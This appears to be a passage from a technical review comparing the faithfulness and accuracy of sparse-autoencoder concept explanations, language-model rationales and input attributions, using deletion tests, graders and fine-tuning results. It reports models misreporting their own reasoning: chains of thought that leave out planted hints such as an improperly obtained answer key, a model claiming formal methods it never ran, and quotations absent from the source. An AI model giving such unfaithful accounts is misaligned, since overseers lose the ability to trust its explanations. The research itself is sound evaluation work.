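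The random passages were also only 80–89% as long as the cited ones. On the rough assumption that the effect of deletion grows in proportion to length, random passages as long as the cited ones would have reduced GPT-5.6-terra's ratio on trial completion from 1.2 to between 0.96 and 1.07, which is hardly different from chance. The same correction would leave System A's ratio above 2.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that deletion tests don't suit explanations written by language models at all. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, change its answer when a comma is removed, or refuse to answer a damaged text. Run-to-run variation would pull the ratio towards 1. For example, if deleting cited and random passages really changed a probability by 0.10 and 0.04, the ratio would be 2.5. If random variation added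 0.05 to each average, the ratio would fall to 0.15/0.09, or about 1.7, even though the explanation was just as faithful. Submitting the unedited protocol several times would show the size of this variation.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that a model may ignore the text and answer from general knowledge, for instance by still predicting a sentiment after every emotional word is removed. This seems less of a problem for the test. If a rationale attributes the answer to certain words and the model gives the same answer without them, the rationale has at least left out something that was enough to produce it. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that such a result can count as evidence of an unfaithful explanation.

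The test also misses much of what a generated rationale contains. The claim that observational studies are usually completed isn't in the rectal-cancer protocol, so nobody can delete it. Shen also couldn't delete quotations that didn't match anything in the protocol. The scores therefore cover only the matching quotations, not the reasoning around them.

Shen's result reasonably suggests that System A's cited passages matter to its completion forecasts more clearly than the language models' quotations matter to theirs. But it comes from a single-author preprint that used one SAE on one layer of one model, and the sample-size results show that it doesn't hold for every task.

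### Rationales and attributions for the same model

Researchers can test two explanations of one model, which avoids comparing two predictors. These studies usually ask the model to name the words that influenced its answer, then compare those words with an input attribution. Many attribution methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a word's representation changed slightly.

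An input attribution scores the words of one text, while an encoder feature is a quantity inside the network that can have the same name in every text. So even if attributions beat rationales, System A's concepts might not. These studies are still useful because they test whether a model can identify the words that affect its output.

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested models on sentence pairs and short biographies of medical workers, whose occupations the models had to identify. They masked the words that each explanation method selected and counted how often the model's label changed.

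Their first results showed how such a test can fail. On the sentence pairs, masking every word of the input changed only 2.3% of Mistral-7B's labels and 0.3% of Llama-2-7B's. The labels barely depended on the sentences, so no choice of input words could have scored well. Masking the instructions as well changed as much as 100% of the labels.

They therefore fine-tuned the open models on each task and repeated the test. The table gives the share of labels that changed when each method could mask as many words as people had marked. For attributions and prompts, it shows the best version tried.

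| Task and model | Attribution | Words the model named | Words people marked | Random words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, Mistral-7B | 53% | 40% | 50% | 33% | 66% |
| Sentence pairs, Llama-2-7B | 61% | 55% | 60% | 45% | 63% |
| Sentence pairs, Llama-3-8B | 56% | 51% | 62% | 37% | 77% |
| Biographies, Mistral-7B | 20% | 19% | 21% | 10% | 84% |
| Biographies, Llama-2-7B | 19% | 18% | 25% | 8% | 75% |
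| Biographies, Llama-3-8B | 15% | 16% | 24% | 6% | 74% |

The words the models named always did better than random words, so the models had some ability to find the words that mattered. But the words chosen by the best attribution method did better still in five of these six cases, and in nine of twelve when a second rule for the number of words is included. The three exceptions are all on the biographies, where the test set is small and the gaps are under two points.

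The column for human annotations is stronger evidence against the prompted explanations. In all six cases, masking the words that people had marked changed more labels than masking the words the model had named. A model that could report on its own computation should be better at identifying the words that affect its labels than people who have never seen that computation.

Part of the gap may come from the models' failure to follow instructions. They sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the text. The researchers limited the number of masked words but couldn't make up a shortfall, so they may have masked fewer words for the prompted explanations than for the attributions.

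The paper's versions report different results for plausibility. In the first version, the words that models named matched the human annotations better than attributions did. With Llama-3-8B on the biographies, for example, the best prompt scored 59 out of 100 for overlap and the best attribution scored 39. A later version reports that attributions matched better in most cases. This discrepancy doesn't affect the masking results, because overlap with human annotations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

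Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, reach the opposite conclusion about faithfulness. They tested four open models on film reviews and on news articles that might describe forced labour. They used only texts that the model had classified correctly, masked the selected words a few at a time, and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. Over the first 5–10% of words, this preference fell faster when they masked the words the model had named than when they masked the words ranked highest by two attribution methods.

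However, the procedure gave the model's words an advantage. The models named sets of words without ranking them, so Brandl and Eberle ranked the words in each set by how much masking them lowered the model's preference, and masked the most damaging ones first. They masked the attributed words in the order each attribution method ranked them. When they masked the model's words in random order instead, the early fall was less pronounced. The models therefore named some words that mattered a great deal, but the researchers had to identify those words by masking. Ranking the top attributed words in the same way would have made the comparison fairer.

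The attribution methods also gave high scores to formatting, such as the start-of-text marker, and to publishers' names and dates in the news articles. A network may depend heavily on the start marker for its internal processing, so a high score for it could be faithful without giving a reader any information about forced labour.

For some news articles, the preference for the right answer fell and then recovered as the researchers masked more words. Brandl and Eberle suggest that masking an influential phrase changes the meaning of the remaining evidence. Whatever the reason, an explanation's score can depend on how many words researchers choose to mask.

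Prompting a model for an attribution also doesn't make it run an attribution method. The numbers it gives may look like gradients or factors on the odds, but they are still generated text. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), three language models explained their judgments of whether two records referred to the same thing, and none ran a formal algorithm. Claude described its scores as rough estimates, ChatGPT-5 claimed to have used formal methods, and Llama-3.1-8B named a different method from one record to the next.

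### Unnatural inputs and softer deletion

A prediction can change after deletion just because the text has become unnatural. A protocol may still read naturally with five sentences removed, but a film review without its adjectives doesn't. Deleting random passages controls for this only partly, since losing a title or a main verb damages the text more than losing an aside. The sufficiency test makes the text even less natural, because it leaves only a few disconnected fragments.

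Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose a softer method that can remove part of a word's representation instead of all of it. The method randomly sets some of the numbers that represent the word to zero, and the word's importance determines how many. If a word has an importance of 0.8 and ten numbers represent it, the comprehensiveness test removes about eight of them and the sufficiency test keeps about eight.

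Softer deletion also uses the size of each word's attribution score, which ordinary deletion ignores. Suppose two attribution methods both select "hate" and "early" in a complaint about mornings. One gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives each 0.5. Ordinary deletion removes the same two words for both methods, so the methods get the same faithfulness score, whereas softer deletion can give them different ones.

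Zhao and Aletras also adjust for how far a prediction can move. They divide the fall in probability after deleting the evidence by the fall after blanking the whole input. If blanking the input lowers a probability from 0.90 to 0.50 and deleting the evidence lowers it to 0.60, the score is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. This adjustment would help compare systems as different as A and B. It would also reveal cases like the untuned Mistral-7B, where even blanking the input barely changes the answer and the score is therefore meaningless.

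To test whether softer deletion improves the scores, Zhao and Aletras paired explanations from five attribution methods with random ones and counted how often the real explanation did better on each score. They used BERT and two related models on four classification tasks.

| Score | Ordinary deletion | Softer deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 39% | 53% |
| Sufficiency | 35% | 46% |

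Softer deletion did better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but only one of the four scores picked the real explanation more often than the 50% expected by chance. Ties may account for some of the failures, because both scores count a rise in probability as no change. Some of the attributions may also have been no more faithful than random scores, and then no test could have told them apart. Either way, a small difference between two explanations on such a test is weak evidence that one is more faithful.

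The softer method would be hard to apply to Shen's comparison. It needs access to the model's word representations, which outsiders don't have for GPT-5.6-terra. It also needs a score for every word, and a quotation only shows whether a word is quoted or not. If quoted words score 1 and all others 0, the softer method removes the entire representation of each quoted word and leaves the others intact, which is the same as ordinary deletion.

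### When the result depends on the grader

Researchers could avoid deletion by planting a cue in the protocol and checking whether each kind of explanation mentions it. They would then have to decide what counts as a mention, which can change the result. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three graders to all 10,276 chains of thought from the earlier experiment with planted hints. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as a reference to the professor's suggestion. The second ran the same search and then passed the chains without a match to a panel of three language models. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

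| Hint | Word search | Word search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data tags | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Automatic grader | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| All cases | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

(The word search's total is inconsistent with its rows. Weighted by the number of cases, its five rates average about 82%.)

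The gap is widest for the professor's opinion. The panel method passed 883 chains that Claude failed, while Claude passed only two that the panel method failed. A chain might mention that a professor favours Saturn, discuss the planets and then give other reasons for choosing Saturn. A word search would pass this chain because it mentions the opinion, but a grader looking for a stated reason would fail it.

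The choice of grader also changes which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve with the panel method, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude, at 68.3%, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young doesn't claim that any of the graders is correct, and without a set of agreed answers, there is no reason to trust the strictest one more than the others. Rates from studies that used different graders can't be compared directly.

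This would be a bigger problem with System A's explanations, because its concept names are often broad. If researchers planted the word "pilot" in a title, most graders would accept "trials labelled feasibility or pilot" as a mention. It is much less clear whether "specifies a numeric quantity of discrete components" mentions a planted limit of two hospitals. A lenient grader could make System A look very faithful only because vague names cover many cues.

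### How to make a fair comparison

The right design depends on the purpose. A hospital choosing between Systems A and B needs to test each explanation on the system that produced it, as Shen did, with the same input length and better-matched random passages. Researchers who want to know which kind of explanation better describes a given model must test both kinds on that model. With an open generator, they could proceed as follows.

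1. Have the model predict the outcome, and record the probability it assigns to the answer itself, not a percentage that it writes.
2. Collect the passages that the model quotes as its reasons.
3. Switch off SAE features inside the same model, find those with the largest effect on the answer, and collect the passages where they are most active.
4. Add passages chosen by an input attribution, by experts and at random.
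5. Trim every selection to the same number of tokens, then delete each one and keep only each one.
6. Repeat the prediction on the unedited protocol to measure random variation.

The features in step 3 need to come from the model's own computation of its answer. A readout trained on trial outcomes, like System A's, would add a second predictor and bring back the original problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers a way to do the trimming. It compares explanations made of single words with those made of longer phrases, and for each text it adds words to the shorter explanations until every explanation removes the same number of tokens. Deleting passages together as well as separately would also account for evidence that appears in more than one passage.

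Even with two separate systems, researchers could delete the passages System A cites and measure how much System B's forecast changes. If it changes as much as when they delete the passages System B itself quotes, those quotations reveal little about System B in particular. They may just be passages that any competent reader would consider important, as the human annotations in the study by Fayyaz and colleagues suggest.

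A fair comparison also needs a test that leaves the text intact and covers the reasoning between the quotations. The simulatability test that Mayne and colleagues used on generators could do this for both systems. Observers would predict each system's forecast for a similar protocol. Mayne and colleagues' main conclusions held when they changed the observers, the prompts and how much the cases could differ.

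The two tests might well give different results. Mayne and colleagues point out that earlier studies using different measures reached conflicting conclusions: one found that larger models explain themselves more faithfully, one found mixed results and one found the reverse. If System A scored higher on deletion and System B scored higher on prediction, System A might be better at locating its evidence and System B at conveying how it would treat another case. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference.

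## What does leaving the encoder frozen cost?

A hospital choosing between Systems A and B needs accurate forecasts as well as faithful explanations. A frozen encoder may limit accuracy because it learned its features for another purpose. The cleanest way to measure any loss of accuracy would be to fine-tune a copy of the encoder on the same labels, give it the same readout and compare the two. Researchers more often compare a frozen encoder with a prompted language model, which has had no training on the task. If the frozen encoder is more accurate, that shows the value of labels, but not how much more accurate the encoder would be if it were fine-tuned.

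### How much each system learns from labels

Prompting changes no weights. A readout learns from labelled cases while its encoder stays the same, and fine-tuning changes the encoder too.

| System | What training on the task changes | Labelled cases | Trained numbers | Calls to a text-writing model per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System B | nothing | none | none | one |
| System A | the weights of a sum | 6,000 protocols | 162 nonzero weights | none |
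| DDxBasis | slots, gates and weights | datasets of 10,015 to 171,374 images | 4.3 million | none |
| Image encoders fine-tuned as rivals to DDxBasis | the encoder and its readout | the same datasets | 85.7 million, plus the readout | none |

System A still runs Llama on every protocol but doesn't use it to generate text, so a prediction takes about half a second, compared with 8 to 12 seconds for the language models that Shen prompted. Setting up System A took about 22,000 language model calls, one to name and one to check each of 11,082 features, but new protocols don't require any more of these calls.

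"Frozen" describes only the encoder. DDxBasis trains about 26,000 times as many parameters as System A, so two systems with frozen encoders can differ greatly in how much they learn from labels.

### The price of readable concepts

Shen tested System A on five yes-or-no questions about clinical trials. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on yes cases and on no cases, so guessing scores 50. The last column shows the scores of a readout that uses the strength of each feature instead of a 1 or a 0.

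| Question | deepseek-v4-flash | GPT-5.6-luna | System A | Readout using strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the trial stop early? | 61.2 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 69.3 |
| Will it last longer than the median? | 63.6 | 66.5 | 74.3 | 76.2 |
| Will there be serious adverse events? | 64.1 | 81.1 | 75.6 | 80.3 |
| Will any participants drop out? | 54.9 | 55.3 | 64.9 | 67.0 |
| Will it enrol more people than the median? | 60.6 | 77.1 | 64.0 | 74.1 |

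System A beats deepseek-v4-flash on every question. It averages almost the same as GPT-5.6-luna (68.7 against 68.9), but System A is well ahead on duration and dropout, and GPT-5.6-luna on adverse events and enrolment.

None of the systems estimates the actual number of participants well. System A's average error was 363 people, compared with 422 for deepseek-v4-flash and 409 for GPT-5.6-luna. Always guessing the median of past trials gives an error of 382, so the language models did worse than this constant guess and System A did only 5% better.

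The readout that uses strengths beats System A on all five questions, by 4.7 points on average and by 10 on enrolment. Shen accepted roughly that loss to get explanations short enough to read. The stronger readout also reads twice as many tokens and records three statistics for each feature, so the gap isn't due only to using ones and zeros.

The SAE itself doesn't seem to lower scores much. Shen fitted a similar readout directly to Llama's activations for four of the questions, and it scored between 2 points lower and 1.1 points higher than the readout that uses strengths. All four differences were small enough to be due to chance.

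System A also needs enough labels. With 750 or 1,500 past trials, a version of its readout scored below 60 on early stopping, while deepseek-v4-flash scored 61.2 without any labels. The readout reached 63.2 with 3,000 trials and 64.0 with 6,000. The benchmark supplies about 42,000 training trials for this question, so more labels might have raised the score further.

Shen recovered some of the lost accuracy by giving deepseek-v4-flash the detected concepts and their past association with the outcome. On 250 protocols, the language model's balanced accuracy on early stopping rose from 61.0 to 71.2, above System A's 65.2. But the forecast then comes from the language model, so System A's sum no longer explains it exactly.

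### A better readout on the same encoder

On medical images, much of the accuracy that a simple readout loses can still be recovered from the frozen encoder. Huang and colleagues compared DDxBasis with a linear probe on the last layer of the same frozen DINOv3. The scores are balanced accuracy, except for chest x-rays, where they measure how well the model ranks images with a finding above those without it.

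| Images | Linear probe | DDxBasis, best single layer | DDxBasis, all 12 layers | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 71.1 | 80.0 | 86.1 | 85.3–87.5 |
| Stained blood cells | 96.6 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 98.9–99.0 |
| Unstained white blood cells | 62.5 | 73.3 | 78.6 | not available |
| Bone-marrow cells | 59.4 | 74.7 | 80.6 | 71.4–75.7 |
| Chest x-rays | 75.2 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 82.3–84.4 |

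DDxBasis scores 12 points higher on average than the linear probe. The specialised models lead by 1.0 to 3.1 points on chest x-rays, but some of them were pre-trained on x-rays or used higher-resolution images. Their published scores also come from different test procedures, so small differences in either direction mean little.

One reason for the gain is that averages lose information about texture. Suppose a feature measures how dark each of four patches is. An evenly coloured lesion has the values 0, 0, 0 and 0, and a mottled one has 1, −1, 1 and −1. Both average 0, so a readout given only the average can't distinguish them, but the average of the squares is 0 for the even lesion and 1 for the mottled one. DDxBasis computes statistics of this kind within each region, including how pairs of numbers vary together.

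The other reason is that layers make different mistakes. On skin lesions, layers at least four apart shared only 37% of their errors, and at least one of the twelve layers was right on 95.9% of the test images. Adding up the layers' scores raised accuracy by 6 points over the best single layer. Adding up the scores of twelve linear probes reached only 76.8% accuracy, so the gain also depended on the better readout at each layer.

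DDxBasis gives a less simple explanation than a linear probe does. A linear probe is a single weighted sum of the encoder's activations, whereas DDxBasis sums the outputs of trained slots and gates, and that sum doesn't explain how those outputs were computed.

DINO-QPM, which Zimmermann and colleagues built on DINOv2, also trains a network between the frozen encoder and the final sum. It identified bird species with 88.3% accuracy and car models with 94.0%, compared with 87.9% and 91.7% for a linear probe on the encoder's summary of the image. The lead on birds may not be real, because DINOv2's developers reported a higher score for their own linear probe, which could combine several layers.

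Cutting DINO-QPM from 50 features to 40, and from five per class to four, didn't lower its accuracy on either dataset, because the model can learn features that work well when only a few are added together. System A lost several points when its explanations were kept short, probably in part because its features were fixed before any outcome data was used.

Zimmermann and colleagues also report results for an older network, ResNet-50, which they trained in full using the same kind of short sum. It scored 82.9% on birds and 92.1% on cars, and each pass through the training data took 40 seconds instead of 6. So a frozen modern encoder can beat a fully trained older one, but this doesn't show that freezing is harmless, because the two networks differ in much more than whether they were frozen.

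The choice of encoder can matter more than the readout. Replacing DINOv2 with the original DINO lowered accuracy on birds to 37.1%. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that DINO's patches contain too little information about the whole image. That can't be the full explanation, because the largest DINOv2 they tried scored even lower on their measure of whole-image information and still reached 86.5% accuracy. They also note that frozen DINO does poorly on these birds with an ordinary linear probe.

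### What fine-tuning adds

With plenty of labels, fine-tuned encoders can match or beat much larger prompted models. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) fine-tuned three BERT-family encoders on datasets with 25,000 to 560,000 training examples and compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the best F1 score for each kind of model.

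| Task | Fine-tuned encoder | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| Short phrases from reviews | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| News topics | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 99.4 | 98.8 |

A million predictions cost between $5 and $33 with the encoders and between $192 and $2,702 with the prompted models. On film reviews, GPT-4o typically answered in 345 milliseconds, while RoBERTa, the most accurate encoder on that task, took 622, so the claim that the encoders are ten to a hundred times faster is too strong. The prompted models are no longer the strongest available.

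The gains from fine-tuning can be much larger when the encoder's original training fits the task badly. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuned CLIP with CLIP used without further training, which classifies images by comparing them with the class names. On photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, fine-tuning raised the score from 8.7 to 47.2 out of 100. On satellite images, it raised accuracy from 20.4% to 68.6%. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs that CLIP already handled fairly well, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 81.3%.

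Fine-tuning trained a readout as well as the encoder, so these gains don't isolate the effect of freezing the encoder either. Training only a readout on frozen CLIP might have produced much of the gains or very little of them.

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet also lowered its accuracy on other datasets. Its average accuracy on four other image datasets fell from 86.7% to 83.1%. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, it fell from 77.7% to 71.3%. A hospital that fine-tuned an encoder on its own past cases might see similar losses on new kinds of cases.

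### What happens to the features

Morelli and colleagues trained an SAE on the original CLIP's image embeddings and applied it unchanged to models fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table shows how similar the embeddings remained overall, how much of their variation the SAE failed to reconstruct, and what share of the originally active features remained active.

| Model | Similarity to the original | Variation not reconstructed | Features still active |
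|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 22% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 128% | 19% |
| Average of the original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 65% | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on any change to the embedding | 1.00 | 23% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty based on SAE features | 0.99 | 25% | 78% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the SAE's reconstruction was worse than a blank one, which is why the figure exceeds 100%. An SAE that no longer fits can't show which concepts survive, so Morelli and colleagues go too far when they conclude that fine-tuning erased about 80% of CLIP's concepts. The model might still represent ladders, for example, along a new direction that the old SAE doesn't contain. But the similarity measure ignores rotation and still fell to 0.40, so the directions didn't just rotate together. Training a new SAE on the fine-tuned model would help show which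 concepts were lost.

The penalty in the last row has two parts:

penalty = a × (change in the embedding that the SAE can't express)² + b × (average strength of features that were inactive before)

The constants a and b weight each part. The second part penalizes activating new features for an image, but not strengthening or weakening those that were already active. In one example, the original CLIP classified a pirate ship as a schooner, and its most active feature was one for schooners. After fine-tuning with the penalty, the schooner and pirate-ship features were both still active, but the pirate-ship feature was now stronger and the classification was correct.

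Keeping the old features didn't reduce accuracy. The model scored 82.9% on ImageNet, compared with 81.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. With the simpler penalty on any change, it reached 82.8%, so the main reason to prefer the SAE version is that it preserves more features. Morelli and colleagues call its performance advantage marginal.

### Does an earlier explanation still hold?

An explanation made before fine-tuning remains true of the old model but may not be true of the new one, even when the feature it names is still active. Suppose a readout gives "ladder" a weight of 1.5. If fine-tuning raises the feature's strength for an image from 0.4 to 1.0, its contribution rises from 0.6 to 1.5, even though its name and weight haven't changed. The name may also no longer fit the feature, so it needs to be checked against images again.

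Even with the SAE-based penalty, about a fifth of the original features dropped out and others changed strength. That model's classifier also reads the embedding directly, and the SAE misses a quarter of the embedding's variation. A list of SAE features would therefore explain its decision only approximately.

Fine-tuning Llama on trial outcomes would also make System A harder to inspect, because some of what the system learned from those outcomes would be in Llama's billions of weights rather than in the readout. A silly association could then change which concepts Llama appears to detect while the readout's weights still looked sensible.

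### Do other explanations become more faithful?

Fine-tuning doesn't make rationales and input attributions obsolete in the same way, because they don't need a fixed set of features and can be produced again from the new model. Fayyaz and colleagues measured whether these explanations also become more faithful when the model is fine-tuned only to classify, without the training on explanations that Doi and colleagues used.

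The masking test measures how often masking words changes the model's label. Fine-tuning raises this rate whichever words are masked, because the model has begun to use the text. For Mistral-7B on sentence pairs, masking random words changed 0.3% of labels before fine-tuning and 27% afterwards. The table therefore subtracts the rate for random words. Its figures are averages over three open models and use one attribution method, which multiplies each word's representation by its gradient.

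| Task | Words the model named: before → after | Words the attribution ranked highest: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | −1 → −3 points | 2 → 17 points |
| Checking claims against evidence | −8 → 2 points | 2 → 5 points |
| Medical biographies | 17 → 10 points | 23 → 15 points |

After fine-tuning, attributions scored clearly higher on the sentence pairs, where the models had been close to guessing. Prompted explanations improved only on checking claims. Both kinds scored lower on the biographies, where the models were already 83–90% accurate. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models had learned more cues, so masking a few words left enough others to support the same label. If so, the explanations may be no less faithful, but they cover a smaller share of the cues that could produce the answer.

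These figures come from a later version of the paper, in which prompted explanations do worse than in the first. On the sentence pairs, the words named by two of the three fine-tuned models did worse than random words, whereas in the first version they did better than random words. Part of this may again come from models naming too few words.

Prompted explanations also became less plausible on the sentence pairs. For Llama-3-8B, their overlap with the words that people had marked fell from 43 to 30 out of 100, while the overlap for the attribution rose from 45 to 49. Training therefore improved the model's answers without improving its explanations, and it may have weakened its ability to follow the instruction to explain.

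### When a frozen encoder is enough

A good first check is to fit an unrestricted readout to the frozen activations. If it does badly, as a linear probe does with the original DINO on birds, the encoder probably doesn't suit the task. A short list of its concepts is then unlikely to do better, and switching encoders or fine-tuning is more likely to help. If the unrestricted readout does well and the readable one doesn't, the loss comes from the concepts. On early stopping, for example, a readout fitted to all of Llama's activations scored 70.4 and System A scored 64.8. Better concepts might close that gap without changing Llama.

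The best method also depends on the number of labels. With a few hundred, a prompted model may be the best option, as it was for early stopping. With several thousand, a small readout can outperform it, but making the readout more flexible at that size doesn't always help. On about 10,000 skin images, methods that learned to combine the features of all the layers reached at most 75.2%, compared with 86.1% from simply adding up the layers' scores. Huang and colleagues attribute this to fitting noise in small training sets. Fine-tuning the encoder becomes more attractive with tens of thousands of labels, although none of these studies shows exactly how many make it worthwhile.

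The last step can be explained exactly even when the encoder is fine-tuned. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned theirs and still computed the bird species from a weighted sum of concepts. The need for features named without reference to the outcomes, or for names that hold across tasks, justifies losing a few points of accuracy by freezing the encoder. A hospital that has to inspect everything its system learned from past patients has a strong reason to freeze the encoder and keep the readout small. A hospital that needs only an exact final sum could fine-tune the encoder, provided it names and checks the features again each time the weights change.

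## What can a reader check and use?

A reader can check whether an explanation's names fit what they label, whether its evidence appears in the input, and what it leaves out. Whether the explanation improves the reader's decisions is a separate question. An explanation whose parts add up exactly to the value it explains can still use names that don't fit, cite evidence that isn't in the input, leave something out, or fail to improve decisions.

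### Who writes the names?

System A's factors come from a fitted sum, but a language model wrote their names. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a prominent way to name SAE features. Researchers collect the passages where a feature is most active and ask a language model to summarise what they share. Earlier work has found some of these names too broad and others a poor match for the feature's meaning. Although the names in a feature-based explanation are generated text, researchers can test them on new texts because each name applies to every text where the feature might be active.

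Shen did this for each of the 11,082 features considered for System A.

1. deepseek-v4-flash reads six passages where the feature is active and six where it isn't, and proposes two names.
2. In a separate call, the same model receives only the names and twelve other passages, and picks out those that fit each name.
3. Shen compares these choices with the feature's real activity, and keeps the better name if it scores at least 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

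A name can pass with one error (0.85) or with two errors of the same kind (0.71), but not with one missed passage and one false alarm (0.67). Of the 1,772 names that passed, 181 led to no errors, 587 to one and 1,004 to two, so more than half passed with the lowest passing score. Some probably passed by luck, especially because Shen chose the better of two names on the same passages used to score them.

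A later test avoided this problem by using separate protocols for writing the names, choosing between them and scoring them. Shen applied the test to the features in System A's readout for trial completion, and to readouts built on neurons and on random directions. In the standard version, the model had to find the passages where a feature was most active. The harder version also included passages where the feature was only weakly active.

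| Features in the readout | Names that passed the standard test | Names that passed the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 46% | 25% |
| Neurons | 25% | 7% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% |

SAE features are clearly easier to name than the alternatives. But all 162 had already passed the first test, and fewer than half passed again with new names and fresh passages. These rates don't apply directly to the names System A prints, but they suggest many of those names are less reliable than the first test implied. The harder test is probably more relevant, because System A can count a concept as present even where its activity is far below its peak.

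The same language model wrote the names and checked them, so a name could work for that model and still confuse a person. In a test in *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people each read descriptions of 50 features and chose which of two similar texts activated each feature. With descriptions from a method called Activation Oracles, they chose correctly for an average of 31.67 of the 50 features, compared with 25 expected from guessing. The paper reports that they did better with its own descriptions.

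Meng and colleagues try to avoid example passages by training a model to name a feature from its direction alone. The names from their best version agreed with the existing names for 56% of features in a strictly filtered sample from the whole dictionary. But a language model had inferred those existing names from example passages, so, as they acknowledge, agreement doesn't show that a name is correct.

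### What a correct name can hide

A naming test checks when a feature is active, but the feature's effect on the output may differ from what its name would lead a reader to expect. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature of Gemma-2-2B that is most active when the model disclaims human qualities, for instance by saying that it is an AI. They subtracted the feature's direction from the activations while the model answered questions such as what fascinates it. Disclaimers fell from 97% of answers to 61%, as one would expect from the name. But the share of answers that spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%, which one would not expect from it. The text remained as varied as usual.

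When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strengthened a similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B, disclaimers fell from 88% of answers to 34%, and the model began to write about contemplation. This is the opposite of what the feature's name suggests, but the model was also partly breaking down. Only 12 of 96 answers passed a check for repetitive text, compared with 89 of 96 before the change.

They then screened the 50 highest-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent case. They attribute this to the text already breaking down at the strengths that changed its style. The evidence therefore comes mainly from one clean example, produced by a push about a quarter as large as the activation. It shows that a name can fit a feature's activity and miss part of its effect, but not how often this happens.

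System A is less exposed to this problem because its readout supplies the effect, which is a factor of 0.65 for the feature named "mentions specific drug names or drug classes". The name only has to describe when the feature is active. The risk arises when someone uses the name to predict what Llama would write if the feature changed.

Leakage is a greater danger for System A. A hypothetical feature might be active whenever a protocol names a drug, but more strongly in protocols from large companies, which share a template. Say its strength is 0.9 in a company's protocol and 0.4 in a university's. A readout with a weight of −1 on the strength adds −0.9 to the company protocol's log-odds of termination and −0.4 to the university's. This difference makes the company protocol's odds about 39% lower, since e^−0.5 is about 0.61. Both explanations would list the drug mention as the reason, although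 the difference between them comes from the sponsor. Checking the feature's name against the text wouldn't reveal this, because both protocols name a drug.

Recording a 1 for each protocol, as System A does, removes this difference but doesn't rule out leakage, because the full pattern of ones and zeros could still identify the sponsor. The readout that uses strengths is more accurate than System A. Leakage may explain some of that advantage, but so may legitimate information, such as how prominently a protocol discusses a drug, and Shen's experiments don't separate the two. The random directions are a reason for caution, since they predicted trial completion almost as well as the SAE features even though four fifths of their names failed the standard test.

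To measure leakage, a reader could give experts the protocols and the concept names and have them fill in the ones and zeros themselves. If the readout's forecasts are much worse with the experts' answers than with the features, the features probably contain information that isn't in the names. Some of the loss could also come from experts' mistakes, so two experts would need to mark each protocol independently.

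### Finding the evidence in the input

The language models copied 77–80% of their quotations from the protocol word for word, and another 4–5% matched with small differences in wording. The remaining 16–19% had no match in the protocol. System A has no such failures because a program copies each passage from the text.

System A's quotations are real, but a reader may not be able to connect them to the concepts, as with the phrase about limited legal capacity, because the concept names seldom share words with the passages beside them. Only 14–24% of the language models' claims share no content words with their quotations, so a reader can usually see why a quotation is there, if it exists. The language models' problem is easier to fix, since a text search can detect and reject quotations that don't appear in the source text before anyone reads the rationale.

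Showing more of the text may help with System A's problem. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), five PhD students each spent half an hour exploring the features of a news classifier. The tool displayed short snippets around the most active word, and a common request was to see the whole article. Sometimes the snippet didn't contain enough context to work out what the feature represented. Copying a snippet into the tool's test box could also change the feature's activity, because the words that had influenced it were missing. Although the students all worked on interpretability, some found features they couldn't interpret, and a trial planner would probably find more.

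Readers also need to know how much an explanation leaves out, which System A reports. In the rectal-cancer example, the five listed concepts carry 42% of the total weight of the concepts present, and the average for sample size is 52%. Readers can ask for the full list, but it is long, and the twenty largest of the 162 weights account for only 40% of the total. A rationale comes with no such figure, so its five pieces of evidence could be nearly everything that influenced the forecast or only a small part of it.

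### A language model as the reader

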